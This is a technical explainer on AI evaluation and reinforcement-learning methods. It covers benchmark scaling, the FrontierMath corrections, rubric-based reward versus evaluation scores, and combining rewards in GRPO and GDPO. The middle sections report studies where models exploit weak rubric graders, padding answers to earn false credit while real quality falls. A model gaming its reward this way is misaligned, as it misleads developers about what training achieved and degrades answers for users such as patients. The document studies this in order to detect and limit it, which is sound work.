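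Estimating the curves is difficult even when the formula is correct. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation tools on answers simulated under 18,000 conditions based on six common benchmarks. The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' capabilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Because the simulated answers followed item response formulas, these errors came from the estimation alone. Real answers that don't fit the formulas would add more error.

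Jiang and colleagues' results apply most directly to fits with thousands of questions and few models. Epoch's index has far fewer curves to estimate, and it doesn't assume that capabilities are normally distributed. But it has few scores for many of its models, so it still has the problem to some degree.

To reduce double counting, *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gives a benchmark less weight if many others have similar descriptions. It uses 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. When Lin and Lin added complete copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 1.95 places out of 354 with equal weights and 0.63 places with the adjusted weights. If models reported different benchmarks, the adjustment could do more harm than good, but calculating the weights separately for each model fixed this. Double counting is therefore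 a real fault, but its effect on rankings in this test was small even with equal weights.

The weights made almost no difference to how well the scale predicted rankings on benchmarks outside the fit. For models with at least three results on well-known benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.839 with the adjusted weights and 0.840 with equal weights. A method that used straight lines instead of curves reached 0.849. Expanding the collection from ten well-known benchmarks to the full set made a larger difference than either choice, raising the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839, perhaps partly because an old benchmark that is too easy for the best models can still separate weaker ones.

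The shape of the curve used to convert scores affects the size of a gap more than it affects a ranking. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the two tests differ only by a constant shift. The slope was 0.98 after the logistic conversion, but 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. The claim that "MMLU-Pro is just harder by a fixed amount" therefore depends on the scale. Even on the logistic scale, the 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23 systems scored on both tests.

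Among seven systems with time horizons on both of METR's suites, the slope of the log horizon on the new suite against the log horizon on the old one was 1.21, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Doubling the time horizon on the old suite therefore corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one. This conversion can be wrong for a particular pair of systems. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 was smaller on the new suite, although the slope implies it should have been larger.

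A fitted scale seems most useful for large gaps and for trends over years, where no single benchmark covers the whole range. For two models that are close together, comparing their scores directly on shared benchmarks is more reliable and needs no assumption about curves.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

A revised benchmark is a new evaluation set, even if it keeps its name. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was revised in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected edition of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of problems.

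| Part of the benchmark | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

On Tier 4, 31 problems stayed the same. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50, or 40%, and had failed all 19 faulty problems because of their faults. On the new edition it would solve the same 20 and anywhere from none to all of the 12 corrected problems, scoring between 47% and 74%. If the corrected problems are about as hard for it as the unchanged ones, it would score about 65%, and the whole 25-point gain would come from the correction.

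No constant can convert old scores into new ones, because models differ in how many of the faulty problems they can really solve. An earlier, much smaller correction affected models unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults in two problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five model configurations had solved it. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected version. These two had also solved the first problem, so the fixes could add about 4 points to their scores and nothing to those of most other models.

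Epoch retested a selection of notable models on the June edition and kept the old results on a separate page. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Scores for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models were to follow. Until then, a reader could easily have compared a GPT Pro model's old score with a Claude Opus model's new one and credited the Claude model with a gain that came from correcting the problems.

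The 31 unchanged problems could serve as anchor tasks between the two editions. In the example, the model solves 20 of them, or 65%, in both editions. Outsiders can't make this comparison because most of the problems and the models' answers are private, but Epoch could publish each model's score on the unchanged problems without revealing the problems themselves.

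## Comparing training reward with evaluation scores

At the end of a training run, a developer usually has an average reward from the last steps and a score on some benchmark. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer medical questions. Between steps 400 and 600, its reward averaged 98.0 out of 100, while its score on a medical benchmark averaged 28.2. The tasks, the criteria and the grader all differ between the two numbers, so the 70-point gap alone does not show how much of the training failed to carry over to new tasks.

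| | Training reward | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | RubricHub-Medical, the training set | 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard, none of them in the training set |
| Criteria | About 30 per prompt, generated by language models | About 12 per prompt, written by physicians |
| Grader | GPT-4o-mini (training grader) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reference grader) |
| Average, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 28.2 |

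The numbers look comparable because both come from rubrics. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise.

### Splitting the 70 points

The remedy is to change one thing at a time. Yang and colleagues had both graders mark the benchmark answers, and the training grader's average was 40.3 points higher than the reference grader's. The training grader therefore gave these answers 28.2 + 40.3 = 68.5, which splits the gap in two:

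98.0 − 28.2 = (98.0 − 68.5) + (68.5 − 28.2) = 29.5 + 40.3 = 69.8

The 40.3-point difference comes entirely from the grader, since the answers and criteria are the same. More than half of the apparent failure to generalise is therefore due to the two graders scoring the same text differently.

The other 29.5 points still combine the effects of new prompts and new rubrics. Separating them would require a set of RubricHub prompts that the model never trained on. If the training grader scored the model's answers to those prompts at 95, unfamiliar prompts would account for 3 points, and the benchmark's different questions and rubrics for the other 26.5. Writing RubricHub-style rubrics for the HealthBench questions would then separate the effect of the questions from that of the rubrics.

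A new kind of rubric can lower a model's score even if the model knows as much medicine as before, because the model doesn't see the criteria when it answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model scored 25% on medical rubrics, according to a panel of three strong graders, and 75% when its instructions included the criteria. A model with a training reward of 98 may therefore have earned part of it by learning which criteria this kind of rubric usually includes.

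The science half of Yang and colleagues' study fits this explanation. The training grader's average fell only from 94.8 on the training prompts to 87.6 on the evaluation set. RubricHub-Science draws on ResearchQA, the same source as the evaluation questions, so the new tasks were much more like the old ones. (The researchers scored only the 368 questions that don't occur in the training set.)

The scoring formula can change as well. HealthBench's official formula subtracts points for each thing an answer does that it shouldn't, then divides by the positive points available. An answer that earns 4 of 10 positive points and avoids a 5-point penalty scores 4/10 = 40%. Under a formula that also gives credit for avoiding the penalty, it scores (4 + 5)/15 = 60%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the same answers from an untrained model score 21.2% with the official formula and 47.4% with the other.

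The size of each part also depends on the order of the changes. If the reference grader had given the training answers 70, changing the grader first would account for 28 points, and changing the tasks and rubrics for the other 41.8. The total would still be 69.8, but the grader's part would be 28 instead of 40.3, so 40.3 isn't a constant to subtract from other training rewards.

The same split helps when comparing two training runs. Rubric Dropout, the method the paper is named after, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step so the model can't rely on any one criterion to earn reward. The table compares ordinary training with runs that dropped about half of the criteria. All the numbers use the full rubrics.

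| Run | Training reward | Evaluation set, training grader | Evaluation set, reference grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, ordinary | 98.0 | 68.5 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, dropout | 97.6 | 68.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, ordinary | 94.8 | 87.6 | 50.4 |
| Science, dropout | 95.7 | 86.9 | 57.4 |

On the science evaluation set, the ordinary run scores 0.7 points higher than the other run under the training grader but 7 points lower under the reference grader. The 7-point gap is the largest in the table, and someone choosing between the runs by the training grader's scores would have missed it, even on new tasks.

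### Changing only the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their main experiment so that only the grader differs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak training grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in both medicine and science. Every 25 steps, the training grader and a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the model's answers to 300 held-out prompts against the same rubrics.

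Before training, they checked how often each candidate grader agreed with the panel's majority. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, they report 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so each is a share of all judgments. The correction for pass/fail graders instead needs the share of unmet criteria that the grader accepts. If 30% of the criteria were met, that share would be 10.3 / 70 = 15%, and the grader would miss 6.8 / 30 = 23% of the met ones. It would accept 33.5% of all criteria (23.2% correctly and 10.3% wrongly), so about 31% of its credits would be false before any training against it.

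To track changes during training, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training grader had rejected at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and accepted at the next. They then calculated the share of these newly accepted criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
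| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and climbing about 25 points. In a third of the false credits across all four runs, the grader accepted an answer that contained only one of the two things the criterion asked for.

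The rate could rise from 39% to 65% without the model finding more ways to fool the grader, because real improvements may have become less frequent. For example, if an early interval brings 60 real improvements and 40 false credits, and a later one brings 20 and 40, the rejected share rises from 40% to 67%. The rising rate shows that less of the new reward reflects improvement, which helps a developer decide when to stop. Because the rate covers only new credits, it doesn't measure the share of all the model's credits that are false.

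The panel can also be wrong. Compared with human experts on about 3,200 judgments in each field, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75, which supports treating it as the weaker grader. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, level with the panel, so these scores don't show which of the two is right about the fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits that the panel rejects.

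For a check outside their own rubrics and graders, the researchers scored both medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

This check changes the tasks, criteria and grader at once, so it can't show which of them causes a gap between reward and score. It can still be used to compare the two runs, because both are scored on the same test at every step. The run with the strong grader ends 3.9 points higher. The fall in the other run is less certain. The paper describes it as losing 25% of the gain from the start to the peak, but its figures give (29.25 − 27.73) / (29.25 − 21.43) = 19%, or 1.5 points. The peak is also the highest of ten checkpoints, so luck probably raised its score.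 Even after the fall, the model scores about 6 points more than before training, so exploitation slowed its progress but didn't cancel it.

### Changing only the criteria

A strong grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three graders compare answers from the untrained model and the model trained against the strong grader in medicine. The panel's majority picked a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 of 500 prompts. Of these, it preferred the trained model on 373 (86%) with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%) without it.

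On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The researchers consider this weighting a likely cause of these changes, though they haven't tested it by changing the rubrics.

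*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal between two sets of written criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro mark its HealthBench answers for *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage uses the criteria specific to each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers did not use in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

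| Criteria | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 | +5.5 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |

When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

The two sets of criteria may differ in difficulty, so the comparison relies on the change within each row. The question sets also differ, with 4,138 questions in the coverage averages and 3,140 in the appropriateness averages. However, each row compares the two models on the same questions, and a small difference in the questions between rows seems unlikely to explain changes of +5.5 and −28.1.

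The researchers trace the reversal to how the reward adds up the criteria. When each criterion earns points separately, an answer can make up for missing an important one by meeting several easy ones. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained new models on identically worded criteria, but grouped them so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Limiting the length of the answers instead raised it only to 27.1.

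*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict with GPT-5.4 as the only reference grader. It measured coverage and *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. Under the usual reward, coverage soon levelled off while precision kept falling, and the trained model's answers won only 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's. When the reward included precision, the trained model won 68.0%. The two trained models had similar coverage, so a coverage score alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

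### When the two curves separate

Training graders were known to diverge from reference graders before rubric training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against small reward models and used a larger one as the reference in place of human judges. Because a reward model's zero is arbitrary, they had to recentre the rewards before comparing them, so that the starting model averaged 0 on each scale. As training continued, the reference reward rose, peaked and then fell, even though the training reward kept improving. *Overoptimisation* is training past that peak, where further gains in the training reward make the system worse by the reference measure.

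Rubric rewards have a fixed scale from 0 to 100, so they need no recentring, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. In the medical run, the training grader's score and the reference score both rose until about step 240. The reference score then fell from its peak of 31.2, while the training grader's score continued rising to 72. In the science run, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

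They argue that the size of the gap between the graders should be ignored, because one may simply be harsher, and that opposite movement is the evidence of exploitation. To test this, let Q be the true quality of the answers at some checkpoint, and let u and v be the errors of the training grader and the reference grader:

training grader's score = Q + u

reference grader's score = Q + v

If u and v are constant, both scores change by as much as Q does, so they can't move in opposite directions. A difference in spread can widen the gap between the scores without any exploitation. For example, if the reference grader gives half as many points as the training grader for the same improvement, a training score of 50 and a reference score of 20 might become 70 and 30, which widens the gap from 30 to 40. But a difference in spread can't make one average rise while the other falls, so opposite movement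 is better evidence of exploitation than a widening gap.

When the two curves move in opposite directions, at least one grader's errors have changed, but the curves alone can't show which. In the medical run, the gap grew from 29 to 44 points, so u − v grew by 15. If the reference grader's errors stayed constant, the training grader became 15 points more generous. The curves would look the same if the training grader's errors had stayed constant and the reference grader had become 15 points harsher, perhaps because it overlooks correct statements in long, repetitive answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims hold if the reference grader's error is constant, but not if it changes with the model's answers.

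Some grading errors change with the answers being graded. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three graders marked the appropriateness of answers from the same two models.

| Grader | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |

All three graders show a fall, but its size varies widely between them. The gap between Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training grader, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from 24 points to 44. The share of criteria that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after training in each of three runs. A constant difference in severity between the two graders can't explain this change.

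Whether training appears to improve a model's answers can even depend on the reference grader. Two graders compared pairs of science answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1%. Either result would have looked conclusive on its own. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two graders seem to weigh those qualities differently.

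Yang and colleagues' further evidence therefore matters more than the curves. At step 600, almost all disagreements over individual criteria were cases where the training grader accepted a criterion that the reference grader rejected. In medicine, this happened for 41.5% of the criteria, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Dropout also helped most on criteria that require substance. In science, the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for criteria about comparisons, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for criteria about examples. This pattern fits a model that has learned to satisfy generic criteria superficially, but the evidence relies on the same reference grader whose errors are in question.

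The answers are more independent evidence, because their faults are visible without a grader. Late in ordinary training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. The case for real deterioration is therefore strong in science, where the reference score also fell by more than 20 points. It is weaker in medicine, where the average for steps 400–600 is only 3 points below the peak, the peak is the best of about 30 checkpoints, and there was one training run per setting.

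Human marks at two checkpoints would test the reference grader directly. If it differs from people by the same amount at the peak and at the end, a change in its errors can't explain the fall. Suppose the grader and the people disagree on a fifth of the criteria. The difference between their marks on one criterion then has a variance of about 0.2. With n criteria checked at each checkpoint, the change in the average difference has a standard error of

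√(2 × 0.2 / n)

The 21.5-point fall in science would equal two standard errors if n were about 35, and the 3-point fall in medicine would if n were about 1,800. The n needed would be higher in practice, because judgments of the same answer on different criteria aren't independent.

### The minimum design

A developer who wants to know whether a rising reward means better answers should have the training grader and the evaluation grader score the same answers to held-out tasks. Scores on the training prompts can't show whether improvements generalize to new tasks, and evaluation tasks that leaked into the training data would hide a failure to generalize.

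Both graders also need to use the full rubric at every checkpoint, even if training used only part of it. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and an answer meets six. Its full score is 60%, but its score on five randomly chosen criteria could range from 20% to 100%. Yang and colleagues' grader judges all the criteria in one call, so recording the full score requires no extra calls.

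Comparing the two requires several checkpoints, because a comparison only at the end of training can't show a peak. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the reference grader cost about 20 times as much as the training grader, so they used it only every 20 steps. They suggest a signal that needs no grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how likely the same model is to write those answers without it. In their four runs, this signal had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The signal could help choose which checkpoints to send to an expensive grader, but a correlation in four related runs isn't enough to replace the grader.

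The untrained model is the baseline because it shows how far apart the two graders' scores were before training could affect either. The table gives an invented run that meets all these conditions.

| Checkpoint | Training grader | Reference grader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Step 200 | 62 | 31 | 31 |
| Step 400 | 70 | 28 | 42 |

The gap between the two graders' scores was 25 points before training and 42 points at the end. Over the whole run, the training grader's score rose by 25 points and the reference grader's by 8, so 17 points of the improvement don't appear in the reference score. Both graders still rate the trained model above the untrained one. From step 200 to step 400, however, the training grader's score rose by 8 points while the reference grader's fell by 3. The developer should have people compare answers from those two checkpoints before releasing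 the later one.

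## Combining rewards or scores from several tasks

Developers usually train on several rewards and report several scores. One training run may reward a model for correct answers, tidy formatting and brevity, and one leaderboard may average ten benchmarks. In a plain sum or average, the component with the larger spread has more influence on the result, whatever weights the designers intended.

Suppose an evaluator averages two benchmarks with equal weight, and their scores are uncorrelated across systems. The standard deviation between systems is 10 points on the first benchmark and 1 point on the second. Because the variances of uncorrelated scores add, the first benchmark accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance in the average. The average will therefore nearly always rank systems in the same order as the first benchmark. A component's influence depends on its weight multiplied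 by its standard deviation, but most reports state only the weight.

### Standardising among answers to one prompt

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train language models on rewards. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the grader gives each answer a reward R. The *advantage* of an answer is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

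Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and an advantage further from zero causes a larger change. Subtracting the mean reward removes any offset shared by all answers to a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, so multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the advantages.

This works well for one reward. With several rewards, developers usually add them and then standardise the sum. In the table, a grader scores four answers to one prompt, giving each 0 or 1 for correctness and up to 10 for style.

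| Answer | Correctness | Style | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each reward is standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | +1 | +1.82 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | +1 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1.82 |

Answer 3 is wrong but ties for best. The two correct answers have an average advantage of 0, and so do the two wrong ones, so this group does not push the model towards correctness.

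For the last column, correctness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and style has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3.04. Answer 2 gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 + (8 − 5.5)/3.04 = 1 + 0.82 = 1.82, which is now clearly the highest score. The correct answers average 0.84 and the wrong ones average −0.84. Answer 3 still scores slightly higher than answer 1 because its lead in style is unusually large.

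*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this order of operations for language models. It standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Finally, it standardises the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Different units aren't the only reason to do this. Suppose a prompt has two answers and two pass/fail rewards. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO gives them −1 and +1. If the other passes both, GRPO still gives −1 and +1, so the second pass earns nothing. Standardising separately gives −2 and +2 in that case. (The paper's own figures are smaller because it divides by n − 1 when it calculates the standard deviation.)

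### What GDPO achieved

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward was 0 or 1 for following the required format, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 for calling the right tool with the right inputs. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored on a public tool-use benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
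|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO scored 2.6 points higher than GRPO on accuracy and 4.3 points higher on format. On a model twice the size, the gains were 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

They then trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so they had the same range. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO kept more answers within the limit in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten of them, lower in four and the same in one.

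GDPO can score higher than GRPO without improving on the untrained model. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. The share of its answers over the length limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. On this test, GDPO's advantage was that it shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

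Standardising each reward separately didn't make the weights work as intended. Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They argue that the length requirement is much easier to satisfy than correctness, so the model learns it first whatever the weight.

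Making the length reward conditional on correctness worked better than weighting it. Giving the reward only to correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same condition, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers over the limit. In the example with four answers, giving the style reward only to correct answers changes the sums to 3, 9, 0 and 0, so both correct answers beat both wrong ones even without separate standardising.

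Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, report a severe case of one reward dominating another. They trained models without an answer key, using two rewards computed from the model's own output. The first was the share of sampled answers that agreed with each other, which lies between 0 and 1. The second, self-certainty, measured how far the model's next-token predictions were from an even spread over its vocabulary, and its value depends on the vocabulary's size. When they added the two before standardising, self-certainty had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates, and accuracy suffered.

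One study standardised each reward separately, as GDPO does, but training still broke down at around step 240 until some of the updates were also restricted. Balancing two rewards doesn't help much if the model can raise both without giving better answers.

### What dividing by the spread costs

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a price even with a single pass/fail reward. If a share p of the answers succeeds, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the advantages are

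success: √((1 − p) / p)

failure: −√(p / (1 − p))

| Successes in 16 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum of sizes | Sum without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 16 | 8 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.9 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

A lone success in a group of 16 attempts gets nearly four times the advantage that each success gets when there are eight. That may be welcome if the model has just solved a hard problem for the first time, but the success may also be a grading error. Suppose a model can't solve a question and the grader wrongly passes 2% of its answers. At least one of 16 attempts will then pass in 28% of groups, and usually only one will, so the error gets the largest advantage in the table.

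If all 16 attempts at a prompt succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are 0. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes the usual response as choosing prompts that the model sometimes solves. The variance of a pass/fail reward is highest at a success rate of 50%.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Researchers had long standardised advantages, but typically across a whole batch, so the advantages for every question were divided by the same number. GRPO instead uses a separate standard deviation for each question. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, uses only the reward minus the group mean. It also removes a second division, by the length of the answer, which had penalised long wrong answers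 less per token than short ones.

In the main experiment, Dr. GRPO kept a small model's wrong answers much shorter without hurting its reasoning scores. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, and the benefit was in length, it gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

The objection is right about single answers, but the table's last two columns show that the evenly split question still has more influence overall than the hard one. Measured by the sum of the sizes, which roughly indicates how strongly a group affects the model, dividing reduces the evenly split question's influence from 4.3 times that of the hard one to 2.1 times.

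*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* offers a defence, or at least an explanation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p, whereas GRPO raises the average of

2 arcsin √p

The GRPO and Dr. GRPO objectives are both highest when the model solves everything, but they increase by different amounts as the success rate rises. Going from 1 success in 16 to 2 adds 0.22 to GRPO's objective, while going from 8 to 9 adds 0.13. Each additional success adds 1/16 to Dr. GRPO's. The extra weight on hard and easy questions is therefore part of GRPO's objective. Someone who wants the highest average success rate has a good reason to drop the division by the standard deviation, but someone who thinks a first success on a hard question is worth more may want to keep it.

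With several rewards, dropping the division by the standard deviation can make training fail badly, as the 0% for correct format in the tool-calling table shows. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific explanation, which they didn't test, is that the division had kept the correctness reward from outweighing the format reward. In a group whose answers differ only in format, the sums differ by at most 1, and GRPO's division scales that difference up to the same spread as in other groups. Without the division, groups whose answers differ in correctness, by up to 6 points, outweigh it.

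Neither choice corrects the group mean, which is only an estimate from a few attempts. Suppose a model's true success rate on a question is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. With 16 attempts per group, groups with no successes contribute nothing to training. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 9.7%, so the mean that training subtracts is too high on average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

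### Equal rewards, unequal gradients

Standardised rewards have the same spread on every task, but some tasks may still influence training more than others. A *gradient* is the list of changes to a model's parameters that would raise the expected reward fastest, and its size determines how far a training step moves the model. One answer's gradient is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. Standardising controls only the advantage, so gradient sizes can still differ between tasks because of the log-probability term.

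*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. One of its two task mixes combined programming, number puzzles, competition mathematics and questions about financial tables. The other had three mathematics sets of different difficulty. Training drew every task equally often and used GRPO, so the advantages were already standardised.

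In the first mix, the squared size of the gradient was up to 15 times larger for programming than for competition mathematics. In the second, it was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for the other sets. Since the square root of 33 is about 5.7, arithmetic moved the model up to 5.7 times as far per step, as if its learning rate were that much higher.

Such an imbalance would be reasonable if the model were learning most from those tasks. Wu and colleagues measured a task's *learning gain* as the rise in its average training reward around a given step. Programming had one of the lowest gains in its mix, and arithmetic had the lowest in its own mix during the second half of training.

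They also tried drawing tasks with larger gradients more often. Average test accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.7 points in five of six comparisons and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but not across tasks. Neither the reward level nor the length of the texts explained the differences in gradient size between tasks.

Comparing learning gains across tasks has the same problem as combining their rewards, because a one-point rise in the arithmetic reward need not be worth the same as a one-point rise in programming. Arithmetic also had little room to rise, since the models ended at 96–99% on it. Wu and colleagues didn't test a correction, so how much harm the imbalance does remains an inference. The result is still a good reason to monitor progress on each task separately, and not to assume that standardising rewards has removed the imbalance.

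### Two ways to put tasks on one scale

Tasks often come with different measures of success, such as exact match for a short answer or word overlap for a summary. Dr. GRPO would leave those differences of scale in place, while GRPO would remove them question by question. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, look for a middle course in training models on long documents. They calculate the standard deviation σ for each prompt, then divide by one figure for the whole task:

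A = (R − group mean) / √(average of σ² over the task's prompts)

Suppose a pass/fail task has two questions, and the model attempts each one 16 times. It solves the first question 8 times and the second once. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, so the shared divisor is 0.39.

| Method | Success on the even question | Success on the hard question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
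| GRPO (each question's own σ) | 1.00 | 3.87 | 3.9 |
| GoLongRL (one divisor per task) | 1.27 | 2.39 | 1.9 |

The ratio is the same as in the raw rewards because both questions share a divisor. A summarising task whose rewards vary by only a few hundredths would get its own, smaller divisor, which would bring its advantages up to about the same size.

Lv and colleagues checked this on their nine tasks by comparing the average size of the advantages in each task. The coefficient of variation across tasks (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.54 with no division, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with their own method.

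The effect on the trained model was small. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0, though it gained 4.5 points on one benchmark and lost 2 on another. The full method also adjusts for difficulty, so the 0.8-point gain doesn't come from the scaling alone. The gain also depends on one setting in that adjustment. Lv and colleagues tried four values on the same benchmarks and reported the best, and two of the other three did worse than plain GRPO.

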